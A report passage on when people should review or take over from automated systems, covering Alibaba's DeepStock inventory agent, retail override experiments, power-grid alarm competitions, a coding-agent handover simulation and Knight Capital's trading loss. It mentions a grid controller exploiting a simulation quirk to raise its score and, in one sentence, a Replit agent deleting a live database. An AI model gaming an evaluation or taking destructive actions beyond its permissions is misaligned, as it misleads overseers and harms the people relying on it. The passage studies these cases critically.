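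These results don't show how much letting buyers override orders affected performance. The new system calculated orders differently and also ended buyers' overrides, so its advantage could come from either change or both. Alibaba did not run the new algorithm both with and without overrides, which would have separated the two effects.

### How DeepStock calculates an order

Alibaba's early RL system took a lot of work to maintain because engineers had to sort similar products into groups and train a separate model for each group. As a result, much of the product range stayed on conventional software that forecasts demand and then calculates an order. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses a single model for all products.

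Its main idea comes from a classic rule of stock control called base stock. The agent does not choose an order directly. It chooses a target level S for total stock, and the order q is whatever is needed to reach it:

q = max(S − I, 0),

where I is the stock in the warehouse plus the stock already on its way. The target is a weighted sum of four measures of demand and a constant:

S = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃f₁ + w₄f₂ + w₅.

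Here d₁ and d₂ are past demand over a short and a long period, and f₁ and f₂ are forecasts for a short and a long period. A neural network sets the five weights using information about the product, such as the season, the lead time and any upcoming promotion.

Suppose demand was 80 units a day recently and 70 over the longer period, and the forecasts are 90 and 70. If the network sets the weights at 2, 1, 5, 2 and 20, the target is 160 + 70 + 450 + 140 + 20 = 840 units. With 300 units in the warehouse and 200 on the way, the agent orders 340. If the units in the warehouse and on the way already totaled 900, it would order nothing.

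A buyer can check a target like this more easily than a bare order quantity, because the buyer can see that 840 units is about ten days' sales. The rule also helps the agent learn. Xie and colleagues compared versions of the same RL method on 5,000 products that the agent had not trained on. Without the base-stock rule and the demand weights, the share of days on which products were out of stock was 10 percentage points higher, and stock sat for about six days longer.

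The rule makes obvious mistakes less likely but does not prevent them, because it is not a built-in limit like the bounds on cooling settings. The network could in principle learn weights that cancel it out, and an absurdly high target would still produce an absurdly large order.

Managers still decide what the agent should aim for by setting business goals in Alibaba's operating system. The software converts these goals into weights in the agent's reward, which combines the stockout rate (the share of days that end with no stock) and the turnover time (average stock divided by average daily sales). In one set of tests, a 1 per cent fall in the stockout rate counted about as much as a two-day fall in turnover time.

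### What the DeepStock rollout measured

Alibaba first tried DeepStock in July 2024 on 10 per cent of its imported products, choosing problem products with plenty of room for improvement. Compared with the change in the other 90 per cent over the same period, their stockout rate fell by 0.83 per cent and their turnover time by 9.53 days. These figures probably overstate the agent's effect, because products chosen for doing unusually badly tend to improve somewhat anyway, and comparing them with ordinary products does not correct for this.

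In April 2025 the company extended DeepStock to all imported products and 87 per cent of domestic ones. That left too few products for a fair comparison, so the team simulated what the earlier algorithms would have ordered, using April's actual delivery times. With DeepStock, turnover time was one day shorter than in the simulation for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no clear difference in stockouts. The comparison is weaker because the delivery times came from a month in which DeepStock placed the orders. If suppliers respond to the size of an order, as Liu and colleagues found, the earlier algorithms might have faced different delays.

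Alibaba estimated that the change cut its stock by 350 million yuan from an assumed average of 5 billion. Columbia Business School puts the reduction at about $50 million and the saving in capital costs at over $1.8 million a year. In July and August 2025, turnover time for imported products was 20 per cent lower than a year earlier, though other changes at the company could explain part of that. By October 2025, DeepStock covered all of the more than 100,000 products whose stock Alibaba managed on Tmall. They were held in about 20 warehouses, making over a million combinations of product and warehouse.

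The gains were largest for the best-selling domestic products, whose turnover time fell by four days. Tmall Mart had earlier assigned slow sellers to algorithms and fast sellers to people. These gains suggest that the division reflected the technology's stage of development more than a lasting limit.

The results compare DeepStock only with earlier algorithms, including older RL models and conventional forecasting tools, not with human buyers. Xie and colleagues also do not say whether a buyer can still change an order.

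Approving every order would be expensive at this scale. Most products come up for a decision every four or seven days. Even at seven days, a million combinations produce about 143,000 decisions a day. If a reviewer spent 20 seconds on each, the work would take almost 800 hours a day. At an assumed wage of $10 an hour, this would cost about $2.9 million a year, more than the estimated saving in capital costs.

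### Car parts that merchants refused to drop

An American car-parts retailer ran the experiment that Alibaba did not, though with a forecasting tool rather than an RL agent. The tool predicted demand from local car registrations, the weather and each product's history, and flagged parts that a store should stop stocking. The retailer's merchants, who choose what the stores sell, could keep a flagged part anyway. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, they rejected the tool's recommendations more than half the time. The company wanted to know whether they were being stubborn or had information that the tool lacked.

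*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a 12-month trial at a retailer, covering more than 30,000 products. The retailer let merchants overrule recommendations in some stores and ignored their decisions in other, randomly chosen stores. Since the same recommendation was overruled in one store and followed in another, the difference in profit measures the effect of the override.

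Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent on average, but raised it by more than 23 per cent for growth-stage parts, which are new to the market. The average was negative because most parts were mature or in decline, and merchants were keeping stock that had little chance of selling. The average loss is less certain than the gain on new parts, because it was only marginally significant in some robustness checks, while the gain remained clear in all of them.

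The gain probably came from private information, which is knowledge that a person has but that is missing from the tool's data. Dealerships usually replace a new car's parts while it is under warranty, so an independent retailer has little sales history to forecast from. The dealerships buy those parts from manufacturers such as Bosch, so the manufacturers know early which ones are failing. Merchants said in interviews that they talk to suppliers about this all the time.

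The experiment also shows the danger of judging overrides by a single average. If the retailer had looked only at the average loss of 5.77 per cent, it might have abolished overrides and lost the merchants' knowledge of new parts. The results for new parts alone might have led it to keep merchants reviewing thousands of old ones at a loss.

### Discounts that Zalando blocked

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, tested price overrides on a much larger scale. Its software sets a discount between 0 and 70 per cent for each product in each country (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, 2024). It forecasts demand at 15 discount levels, then picks the discounts with the highest expected profit, given a revenue target. Like the car-parts tool, it calculates from forecasts and is not an RL agent.

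Category managers, who specialise in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can propose a deeper discount than the software's. They follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it appears in the sales data, but they propose the same discount for every country, while the software sets a different one for each. At the time of the study, human discounts accounted for about 15 per cent of revenue but only 7 per cent of profit.

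Zalando randomly chose groups of similar products and blocked managers' discounts on them, so the software's prices applied. It randomised groups because a shopper who finds one coat too expensive may buy a similar one, which would distort a comparison between single products.

A pilot covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. To limit the risk to the business, it included only the worse half of the proposed discounts, ranked by the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the software's. A later experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every human discount.

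| Effect of blocking human discounts (Huelden and colleagues) | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: worse half of proposed discounts | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Full experiment: all products with a human discount | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Full experiment: worse half of those discounts | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Full experiment: better half of those discounts | −50% | −51% | −32% |
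| Full experiment: Zalando's whole range | −6% | −4% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |

In the pilot, blocking the discounts raised prices by roughly a third, and profit more than tripled even though sales fell by two-thirds. The profit figure needs caution because one half of the pilot's products would have made a loss with the discounts in place, and percentage changes become very large when the starting figure is close to zero. In the full experiment, the estimated gain from blocking the worse half was only 11 per cent and was not statistically significant. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the smaller sample, but the estimate is also far lower. Plausible values range from a loss of about 9 per cent to a gain of about 30 per cent, far below the pilot's result.

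The stronger finding is that blocking the discounts in the better half cut profit by 32 per cent, so the managers' knowledge was very valuable on these products. Both trials were short, however, so the results may understate what discounts are worth. A coat left unsold at the higher price in January may need an even deeper discount in March, and a two-week trial would miss that loss.

Huelden and colleagues think the good discounts succeeded partly because they exceeded the software's limits. Zalando restricts how much the software can change a price in one week and how deep a discount it can choose, in case a forecast is badly wrong. These limits reduce profit when an unusual price is best, but a category manager with good reason to expect weak demand can exceed them. Human judgement was therefore most valuable where the company had restricted the software for safety, which suggests using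 people to grant exceptions to a limit rather than to check every ordinary decision.

Zalando could predict fairly well which overrides would be profitable, using a calculation it already ran for other purposes. It could allow those and block the rest. That would reverse the usual human approval process, because a person would propose an exception and the software would accept or reject it.

### When private information is worth having

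A person with private information can still make a forecast worse. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) set out the condition under which an adjustment helps. Let ε be the error in the software's forecast and η the change that a merchant makes to it. The variance of the error after the change is

Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2Cov(ε, η).

The second term is noise that the merchant adds. The third is negative if the merchant tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The adjustment reduces the variance only if

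Cov(ε, η) < −½Var(η).

Suppose the software's forecast is 10 units too high for one product and 10 too low for another, a variance of 100. A merchant who changes the forecasts by −6 and +6 leaves errors of 4 units, and the variance falls to 16. A merchant who changes them by −25 and +25 has picked the right direction both times but leaves errors of 15 units, so the variance rises to 225. To improve the forecasts, a merchant has to know roughly how far off they are as well as in which direction.

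The three researchers tested this at a chain of spare-parts shops, where merchants could change the demand forecast that an algorithm used to manage stock. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that these changes raised profitability by an average of 4.92 per cent compared with full automation. The changes added a variance of 2,361 to the forecasts, but the covariance, which counts twice in the total, was −2,065, so total variance fell by 1,768. The average adjustment was close to zero, so the benefit came from merchants' knowledge of particular products rather than from correcting a constant bias, which software could do by itself.

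This result was a gain, in contrast to the loss of 5.77 per cent in 2020. In the later experiment merchants gave the software a number to use in its decision, whereas in the earlier one they overruled its final decision. Changing the input may be better, because it uses what merchants know about demand without relying on them to calculate the best stock. But the products and tools also differed, so the two trials alone are not enough to establish this.

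New products again benefited most. Merchants' changes cut the mean squared error of forecasts for growth-stage products by about 60 per cent and made almost no difference for established ones. The gains also depended on a product's gross margin, which is the profit per unit multiplied by the number sold. Kesavan and colleagues divided the 17,476 products into tenths by this measure.

| Products by gross margin | Effect of merchants' changes on profit | Cumulative share of the total gain |
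|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | Higher | 66% |
| Second tenth | Higher | 97% |
| Third tenth | Higher | 107% |
| Fourth to sixth tenths | No clear effect | 109% |
| Seventh to ninth tenths | Lower | 99% |
| Bottom tenth | No clear effect | 100% |

By these figures, merchants would have earned the company about 7 per cent more by reviewing only the top 30 per cent of products than they did by reviewing everything. The true advantage is probably a little smaller, because the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing the results. But the pattern matches the earlier model of review costs for cash machines.

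### Whether people override at the right times

Among established products, the merchants changed the forecasts for 82 per cent of those with high margins and 79 per cent of those with low margins, so they did not concentrate on the products where they could help. An organisation that lets reviewers choose what to override should therefore not assume that they will choose well.

Other studies of non-RL tools support this. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) examined store managers who could change automatic orders. The managers postponed orders that the system recommended, rushed to order when it recommended none, and increased the quantities. They complied least when the algorithm was most precise, perhaps because demand was then steady and the job looked easy. They were more likely to accept the recommendation when demand was hard to forecast, which is when their own knowledge would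 have been most useful.

Managers can override a tool out of habit as much as knowledge. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines how managers at Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, responded to a pricing tool for clearance sales that had raised revenue by almost 6 per cent in a pilot. After the full launch, they kept following an older rule of thumb based on how long the stock would last, even though their goal was revenue. Showing them the revenue measure the tool maximised had no significant effect. When Zara added a reference point that made the measure easier to interpret, franchise managers followed the tool's advice 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4 per cent.

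Workload affected the two groups at Zara differently. When there were more prices to set, managers of Zara's own stores departed from the advice more often, while franchise managers showed a weak tendency to accept it more. Pressure therefore does not always turn reviewers into rubber stamps. Some respond by going back to what they did before the software arrived. (Reviewers' incentives matter too, as in supermarkets where store managers' goals differ from the ordering system's aim of cutting costs.)

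There is also evidence of managers using their discretion well. Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, studied a chain that introduced a simple tool based on moving averages of past sales. Store managers ordered popular items earlier or in larger quantities than the tool recommended, and explained in interviews that they expected rises in demand it had not yet detected. Compared with stores that had no tool, stores with it improved their service levels by 2.9 per cent without holding more stock, and their managers spent 36.5 per cent less time on ordering. This comparison does not show what the overrides contributed, but it does suggest how much work remains when people keep the final say, in this case nearly two-thirds of the original ordering time.

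A moving average reacts slowly, so a manager has many chances to improve on it. There are fewer chances with an RL agent that already uses promotions, page views and social media trends, and the multi-agent system at Alibaba also learned suppliers' behaviour from data. People can still add information that is not yet in any database, such as a supplier's warning about a factory closure. A buyer could enter that warning as a revised forecast or lead time and let the agent calculate the order. The spare-parts experiment suggests that this could work, although its tool was not an RL agent.

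### Who answers for a bad order

When a buyer chose the order quantity, a manager could ask the buyer to explain it. Xie and colleagues do not say whom Alibaba asks now, and Chicago Booth's account of the earlier system does not cover this either. The field experiments on overrides measured profit and did not examine this question.

Alibaba bears most of the financial loss from a bad order because it owns the stock that DeepStock manages and pays for goods that nobody buys. Suppliers bear some of the cost when orders fluctuate, and customers may find a product unavailable, though they will rarely have a legal claim. Accountability for a bad order is therefore mainly an internal matter for the company.

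Suppose DeepStock orders 50,000 bottles of sunscreen for a promotion that the marketing department has cancelled. The record might show the target level, the five weights and the forecasts behind them, but it would not show why the cancelled promotion was still in the data. Marketing or whoever maintains the link between the two systems should answer for that. If the agent kept ordering too much across thousands of products, the company should question the managers who set the balance between stockouts and turnover, and the team that retrains the agent about every six weeks. It should not hold buyers responsible for either problem if they can no longer change orders.

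Keeping people in the process does not guarantee a better answer. At Zalando, pricing managers have to approve the discounts that category managers propose, but they approve or reject them in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts suits their country, not whether each price is sensible. Like the operators of a cooling plant, they can answer for the overall result but hardly for a single item. If Zalando started to block discounts automatically, and a pair of boots stayed unsold because the software had refused a good discount, the category manager could point to the proposal, and the person who set the blocking rule would have to explain the loss.

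## Handing control to a person: power-grid and coding-agent simulations

An organisation can let an agent run alone and call a person only when trouble seems likely. This takes far less labour than approving every stock order, but it works only if the call comes early enough and not too often. Researchers have studied when to hand over control in simulated power grids and in a simulated software project. No real person took over in either simulation, so the results show how well software can time the handover but not how much harm a person would have prevented.

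### Keeping a simulated grid running

"Learning to run a power network" is a series of competitions in which programs control a simulated electricity grid. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2021 edition, which attracted 100 participants. Researchers at RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage grid, helped to organise that edition.

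The agent runs the grid for a week in five-minute steps, making 2,016 decisions. Each power line can carry only so much current before it overheats, and a line that stays overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnects itself. Its power then flows through other lines, which may overload in turn. To prevent this, the agent can switch lines on or off, or regroup the connections inside a substation, at little cost. It can also change how much each power station produces, which is expensive. There are more than 70,000 possible switching actions.

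A simulated opponent cuts one of ten power lines about once a day, for two to eight hours, and tends to pick heavily loaded ones. The agent fails, and the week ends, as soon as any customers lose power.

### Alarms and the attention budget

In 2021 the organisers added a way for the agent to ask for help. At any step it could raise an alarm and name one of three areas of the grid where it expected trouble. An agent that raised alarms constantly would be useless to an operator, so each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget". The budget could hold at most three units and refilled at 1.5 units a day. An agent with a full budget could raise three alarms in quick succession but then had to wait 16 hours for the next.

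The organisers wanted the alarm to come 35 minutes before a blackout, to give an operator time to study the problem. Alarms in the last ten minutes, or more than an hour ahead, did not count. For an alarm m minutes before the blackout, the score was

S = 100 × [1 − ((35 − m)/25)²] × F,

where F is 1 if the agent named the right area and two-thirds if it did not. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but its published scores fit the squared version.)

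If a blackout begins at 18:00 and the agent raised an alarm for the wrong area at 17:40, the alarm score is 100 × (1 − 0.36) × ⅔ = 42.7. The 0.36 is the penalty for raising the alarm 15 minutes later than the ideal time, and the ⅔ reflects the wrong area. An alarm for the right area would have scored 64 at 17:40 and the full 100 at 17:25. An alarm at 17:52 scores −200, the same as no alarm. A week without a blackout scores 100 however many alarms the agent raised. The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total, and the cost of running the grid determined the rest.

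An alarm had no effect on the grid because no operator was there to respond. Marot and colleagues also don't support the size of the budget with measurements of real operators. In a real control room, nobody would want software to block a fourth alarm during a bad night. The operator would receive it but might be too busy to act on it, which is a different problem from the one the agents faced.

### What the alarms caught and missed

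The competition poses an RL problem, but neither of the top two agents relied purely on RL. The winner, Xd_silly, combined neural networks with simulation, while the runner-up, SupremaciaChina, relied mostly on rules and simulation. Both reused actions that an earlier winner had learned.

| Result over 24 test weeks (Marot and colleagues) | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed without a blackout | 16 | 16 |
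| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Changes to the grid per week | 23.5 | 26.5 |
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |

If an operator had saved the grid after every valid alarm, the winning agent would have completed 21 weeks instead of 16. Three blackouts would still have occurred because the agent raised its last alarm ten minutes before each collapse, which was too late to count. The same happened in three of the runner-up's four unwarned blackouts. These late alarms often followed the loss of a high-voltage line, which left little time to act. Handing control to a person does not help much with failures this sudden. Operating the grid with more spare capacity might help, though it would cost more.

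In its other miss, the runner-up wasted its budget. It raised an alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, ran out of budget, and then made a long series of changes that took the grid far from its normal layout. The winner got through the same evening with four changes. It was also more selective about alarms. It searched up to four steps ahead for actions that would relieve an overload, and raised an alarm only if it found none.

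The published scores imply that only one of the nine valid alarms named the area where the trouble was, whereas random guessing would have been right about three times. Nine alarms are too few to show that the agents did worse than chance, but an operator who trusted these alarms would usually have started looking in the wrong place.

Most alarms did not precede a blackout. At the rates in the table, the winner raised roughly 80 alarms to give five useful warnings, and the runner-up more than 100 to give four. Some of the other alarms may have flagged real dangers that the agents then avoided. Even so, an operator who saw so many alarms without a blackout might have responded more slowly to the next one.

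The winner changed the grid only three or four times a day, so a person could have approved every change without much more labour. But that person would have had to be available within minutes at any hour, because an overloaded line soon disconnects. Approval would also have missed cases where the agent's mistake was to do nothing. An alarm can cover those cases, since the agent can raise one without proposing an action.

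Marot and colleagues also tested how well simple rules could predict different agents' failures. One rule raised an alarm when a line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios when the agent did nothing, but in only 10 when a more capable agent ran the grid. A better rule, which also simulated the loss of further lines, raised these numbers to 21 and 13. The capable agent solved many of the problems that set off the alarm, so the rule wasted its alarm budget on them, and the remaining failures were harder to predict. If this holds elsewhere, handovers become harder to time as agents improve, although there are fewer failures to catch.

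### From alarms to control rooms

AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, planned a competition in each field for 2026. The power-grid competition had no alarm score. Operating costs determined 80 per cent of the score and use of the available renewable energy determined the other 20 per cent, according to Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*. Their controller completed 189 of 208 test weeks, or 91 per cent. The best agents of 2021 completed two-thirds, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the grid, the opponent and the rules had all changed.

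That controller uses optimisation rather than RL to find promising actions, then simulates the next ten minutes to choose among them. The team tried adding learned components, but none gave a detectable improvement. Some were meant to predict which actions would keep the grid running 40 to 200 steps later (roughly 3 to 17 hours), but they ranked the actions only slightly better than chance. An alarm that gives an operator several hours' notice may therefore be hard to build.

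Part of the controller's success came from a quirk in the simulation's rules. The simulated opponent cancels an attack on a region if one of the lines it can attack there is already out of service. The team therefore had the controller keep one such line switched off in each of the three regions whenever conditions allowed. Over 764 practice weeks, this cut attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed weeks from 679 to 706. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a more flexible attacker could exploit the missing lines. The tactic also would not prevent storm damage. A good competition score is therefore weak evidence that a controller can safely run without approval, and somebody should examine how the controller earned it before deciding whether to require approval.

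The controller made 99% of its decisions within 0.77 seconds, and a new decision was due every five minutes. An operator would have had most of that interval to consider each proposal, so requiring approval need not slow such a controller down if the operator is already watching.

Real control rooms have used automation more cautiously than the competitions have. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) notes that few power systems use RL controllers in practice. The best-documented study with operators is of GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch grid operator TenneT that suggests ways to relieve overloads expected within the next 24 hours. It uses optimisation rather than RL, and operators make every decision and carry it out themselves. It presents several options with the evidence for and against each, rather than one recommendation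 to accept or reject. This should make operators less likely to follow it blindly.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of all eight senior operators who use the tool. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. All eight finished, four of them without help. Their trust in AI tools averaged 69 out of 100. Three operators also rated the workload, and they put it at zero out of 100, but the researchers had chosen two of them because they had done especially well on the tasks.

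The tool gave no poor advice during the test, so the study did not test whether the operators would notice any. Operators sometimes skipped the drawing that shows exactly which switches to change, because they already knew the actions. Skipping it saves time when the advice is right, but could also lead them to miss poor advice, because an unusual switching action would be easiest to spot in the drawing.

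AI4REALNET has since returned to alarms with AINETUS, an open-source assistant whose functions include predicting when an RL agent will fail. LF Energy describes AINETUS as a source of recommendations for grid operators. According to Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, the parts were planned to be combined on a system at RTE in April 2026. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, reports that the project has also prepared ways to measure operators' workload and trust. But no trial published up to December 2026 appears to have had operators respond to an RL agent's alarms on a live grid.

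### How one coding error can lead to another

The grid agents tried to predict failures. An error that has already happened could also signal the need for a handover, because one mistake may lead to more. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) study this in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, using records of coding agents built on language models.

The coding-agent paper distinguishes between action errors, such as a command that cannot work, and state errors, which are false beliefs about the project. In one record, an agent tried to read a file at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already seen that step in the code.

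Their model is a Hawkes process, which statisticians also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Each error temporarily raises the rate of further errors. In the version that Yan and colleagues simulate, the rate of each kind of error is

λ = μ + (1 − e) Σ A(1 + 2r)^(−3/2).

Here μ is the background rate, which does not depend on past errors. The sum runs over all past errors, and r is the time since each one. A is 0.4 if the past error was of the same kind and 0.1 if of the other kind. The effort a person puts into checking, e, runs from 0 to 1. The simulated project lasts eight units of time, which one can think of as an eight-hour day.

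State errors have a background rate of 0.35 an hour. With no checking, the rate jumps to 0.75 just after an error, then falls to 0.43 after an hour without another. If a person checks with an effort of 0.9, the rate rises only to 0.39 just after an error. Yan and colleagues chose these numbers for the simulation and did not estimate them from the records.

The records offer some support for the general idea. The team reviewed 163 sessions from five software projects, fitted its models on 85 and tested them on the other 78, which contained 52 incidents. A model that took past errors into account predicted the timing of incidents better than one that did not. The gain in log-likelihood was 10.0, with a 90 per cent interval from 3.0 to 17.6, which is equivalent to a likelihood 1.21 times as high per incident, on average. The team found a similar advantage when predicting which decisions would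 fail in a second dataset of 950 runs on a benchmark for agents.

The 78 test sessions provide less evidence than they might seem to, because 49 had no incident and 21 had one, leaving only eight that could show one error following another. An earlier test on 26 sessions had found a gain in timing of 1.9, which was not distinguishable from zero. Yan and colleagues then enlarged the test set after they had already explored the data, and they call the analysis exploratory.

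Yan and colleagues acknowledge that errors may also cluster because a task is hard, even if no error affects the next. This matters for handovers because correcting the first error prevents later ones only if it helped to cause them. If the task is simply hard, the person would have to do the work better than the agent. Yan and colleagues also cite experiments in which planting mistakes in a model's earlier steps made its later steps less accurate. This is better evidence that errors spread, but the effect did not appear in the models that reasoned before answering.

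### A learned rule for handing over

The simulated project runs in one of two modes. In the human-directed mode, a person chooses what to do and how carefully to check the AI's suggestions. In the autonomous mode, a fixed AI does the work with almost no checking. The fixed cost is 3.25 an hour in the human-directed mode and 1.5 in the autonomous mode. Other costs depend on effort and activity, and each switch between modes adds 0.2.

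An RL agent learns the supervisor's rule for switching between the modes by trial and reward, while the AI doing the work stays the same. The rule takes in the time, the project's quality, the current mode and the errors so far. The software tracks when errors occurred with a set of counters that each go up by one after an error and then fade at different speeds. From these inputs, a neural network sets how urgently to switch and, while a person is in control, what to do and how much to check.

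The reward counts progress and final quality, minus operating costs, switching costs and a heavy penalty for instability. Higher scores are better, but the units have no meaning outside the simulation. When the AI started in control, the learned rule scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for permanent AI control. When a person started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for permanent human control. Permanent human control gave the best final quality and the least instability, and the learned rule outscored it only because the rule had lower costs.

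Of the eight RL methods the team tried, only this one did better than permanent human control. The same method without the fading counters scored −97.2 from a human start, which is worse than never handing over. Yan and colleagues trained each rule once for the comparison, so it is unclear how much of the ranking is due to chance.

They then varied the fixed cost of human control and trained a new rule for each value. The table gives results for projects that start with the AI in control.

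| Fixed cost of human control (multiple of 3.25) | Time under human control | Errors per project | Errors above the background 4.8 | Projects with a burst of errors | Final quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 76% | 5.05 | 0.25 | 37% | 1.82 |
| 1.00 | 46% | 5.40 | 0.60 | 46% | 1.81 |
| 1.25 | 14% | 6.20 | 1.40 | 57% | 1.30 |

A burst is at least three errors within an hour. Raising the fixed cost from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level increased errors from 5.05 to 6.20, or 23 per cent. By assumption, checking does not reduce the background rates of the two kinds of error, which add up to 0.6 an hour, or 4.8 over the project. A supervisor can affect only the errors caused by earlier errors, which rose more than fivefold, from about 0.25 to 1.40.

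Switching back and forth is worthwhile only under some conditions. When errors spread half as strongly, a project that started with the AI in control spent less than 1 per cent of its time under human control. When human control cost a quarter less, a project that started with a person kept that person in charge for 99.6 per cent of the time. In such cases a fixed arrangement does nearly as well and is easier to explain. (The T(a) model of review costs likewise favours a mixture only when the expected harm lies within a certain range.)

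The starting mode also matters more when the fee for each handover is higher. Doubling the fee reduced human control slightly, from 46 to 43 per cent of the time, in projects that started with the AI, but increased it from 58 to 82 per cent in projects that started with a person. An organisation with costly handovers should therefore choose carefully who is in control by default.

### Assumptions behind the handover results

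The simulated supervisor learns of every error as soon as it happens, but real supervisors often do not. Yan and colleagues identified errors in the coding records by reading them afterwards, sometimes with evidence that appeared only later. By their formula, without checking, 29 per cent of the further errors that an error directly causes would occur within half an hour and 42 per cent within an hour, so a person told of the error an hour late would be too late to prevent that 42 per cent. They leave such delays to future work but note that delays could make sustained supervision more valuable. The model also omits false reports of errors, which would cause needless handovers.

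The second assumption is that checking reduces the spread of errors. The coding records cannot test this because they do not compare sessions with more and less checking. Yan and colleagues rely on earlier experiments in which human feedback helped models repair code, though how much it helped depended on the quality of the feedback. In the simulation, an effort of 0.9 always removes 90 per cent of the spread. A reviewer who is tired or has automation bias may put in the same effort and remove much less. The simulation also leaves out mistakes that people make because they take over unfamiliar work partway through.

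The benefits of handing control to a person are simulated. The simulator generates errors with the same kind of fading memory that the learned rule uses to track them, which favours the rule. If real errors mostly come from hard tasks, or from one bad instruction at the start, the rule's fading counters could be much less useful. A fair test would randomly assign real coding sessions to different handover rules and compare errors, delays and human hours.

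The rule also cannot trigger an immediate stop, because it sets only the rate of switching and the exact moment is random. Even at the highest rate allowed, the average wait is 15 minutes of the eight-hour day. This delay might be acceptable for errors that build up slowly, but not for a single destructive command, such as the one a Replit agent used to delete a live database in July 2025. Yan and colleagues treat restricted permissions as the first line of defence and leave emergency overrides out of the model.

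Two of the five authors, Roze and Upadhyay, list Stoa as their affiliation and use e-mail addresses ending in ".insure". This suggests that Stoa is an insurance business, but a web search found no page about the company to confirm it. The affiliation is relevant because an insurer would have an obvious use for a model of how AI errors accumulate, but the limits of the results come from the assumptions above, which the paper states openly.

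### Who answers for a missed alarm or a late takeover

Bessa writes that "humans remain accountable" when AI helps run critical infrastructure, but this leaves open which humans. The grid competition and the coding simulation don't settle the question, since no real blackout or failed project followed. They do help separate the possible causes of a bad handover, and different people can explain each cause.

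If a grid agent raises an alarm ten minutes before a blackout, as the winner did three times, the operator on duty can hardly be expected to study the problem and fix it in time. A forum should question the people who tested the agent, knew how often its warnings came too late, and allowed it to run alone anyway. If the agent raised no alarm because it had used up its budget, whoever set the budget should explain why the limit was worth the risk. The operator has more to answer for if the alarm came 35 minutes ahead and named the right area, but the operator ignored it. Even then, the forum should ask how many earlier alarms had been false and how many other screens the operator was watching. As with cooling plants, managers share responsibility for an operator's slow takeover if they never had operators practise running the system without the agent.

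With a learned handover rule, a late takeover can have a less visible cause. If a software company cuts its supervisors from ten to five and sets a higher cost for their time, the retrained rule will hand over less often and allow more errors, as in the table. The managers who set the cost chose that outcome, whether or not they realised it. No supervisor was careless, and the rule worked as its reward specified.

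To trace this afterwards, the company would need a record of which errors the monitoring software reported and when, the urgency the rule set for switching, and when the person took control. If the monitoring software missed the errors, its owner should explain the failure. If the rule set a low urgency despite several reported errors, the people who chose its reward and approved it for use should explain why. If the urgency was high but the switch happened to come late, the company has to justify leaving the timing of the takeover to chance.

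## Trading losses at Knight Capital and Citigroup

The losses at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup's mistakes in 2020 and 2022 were operational risk events, though no RL agent caused them. In each case, ordinary software carried out an instruction that somebody had got wrong. Unlike the simulated blackouts and coding projects, these failures had victims, and official records show which controls worked and who paid.

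### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates US share trading. Knight settled without admitting or denying its findings.)

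In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 it moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, but did not test whether Power Peg would still stop once an order was complete.

A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. No second technician reviewed the deployment, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion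 short, and lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automated e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not linked to the router. The monitoring screen sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. The staff had full authority to act, but they made the problem worse because they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router.

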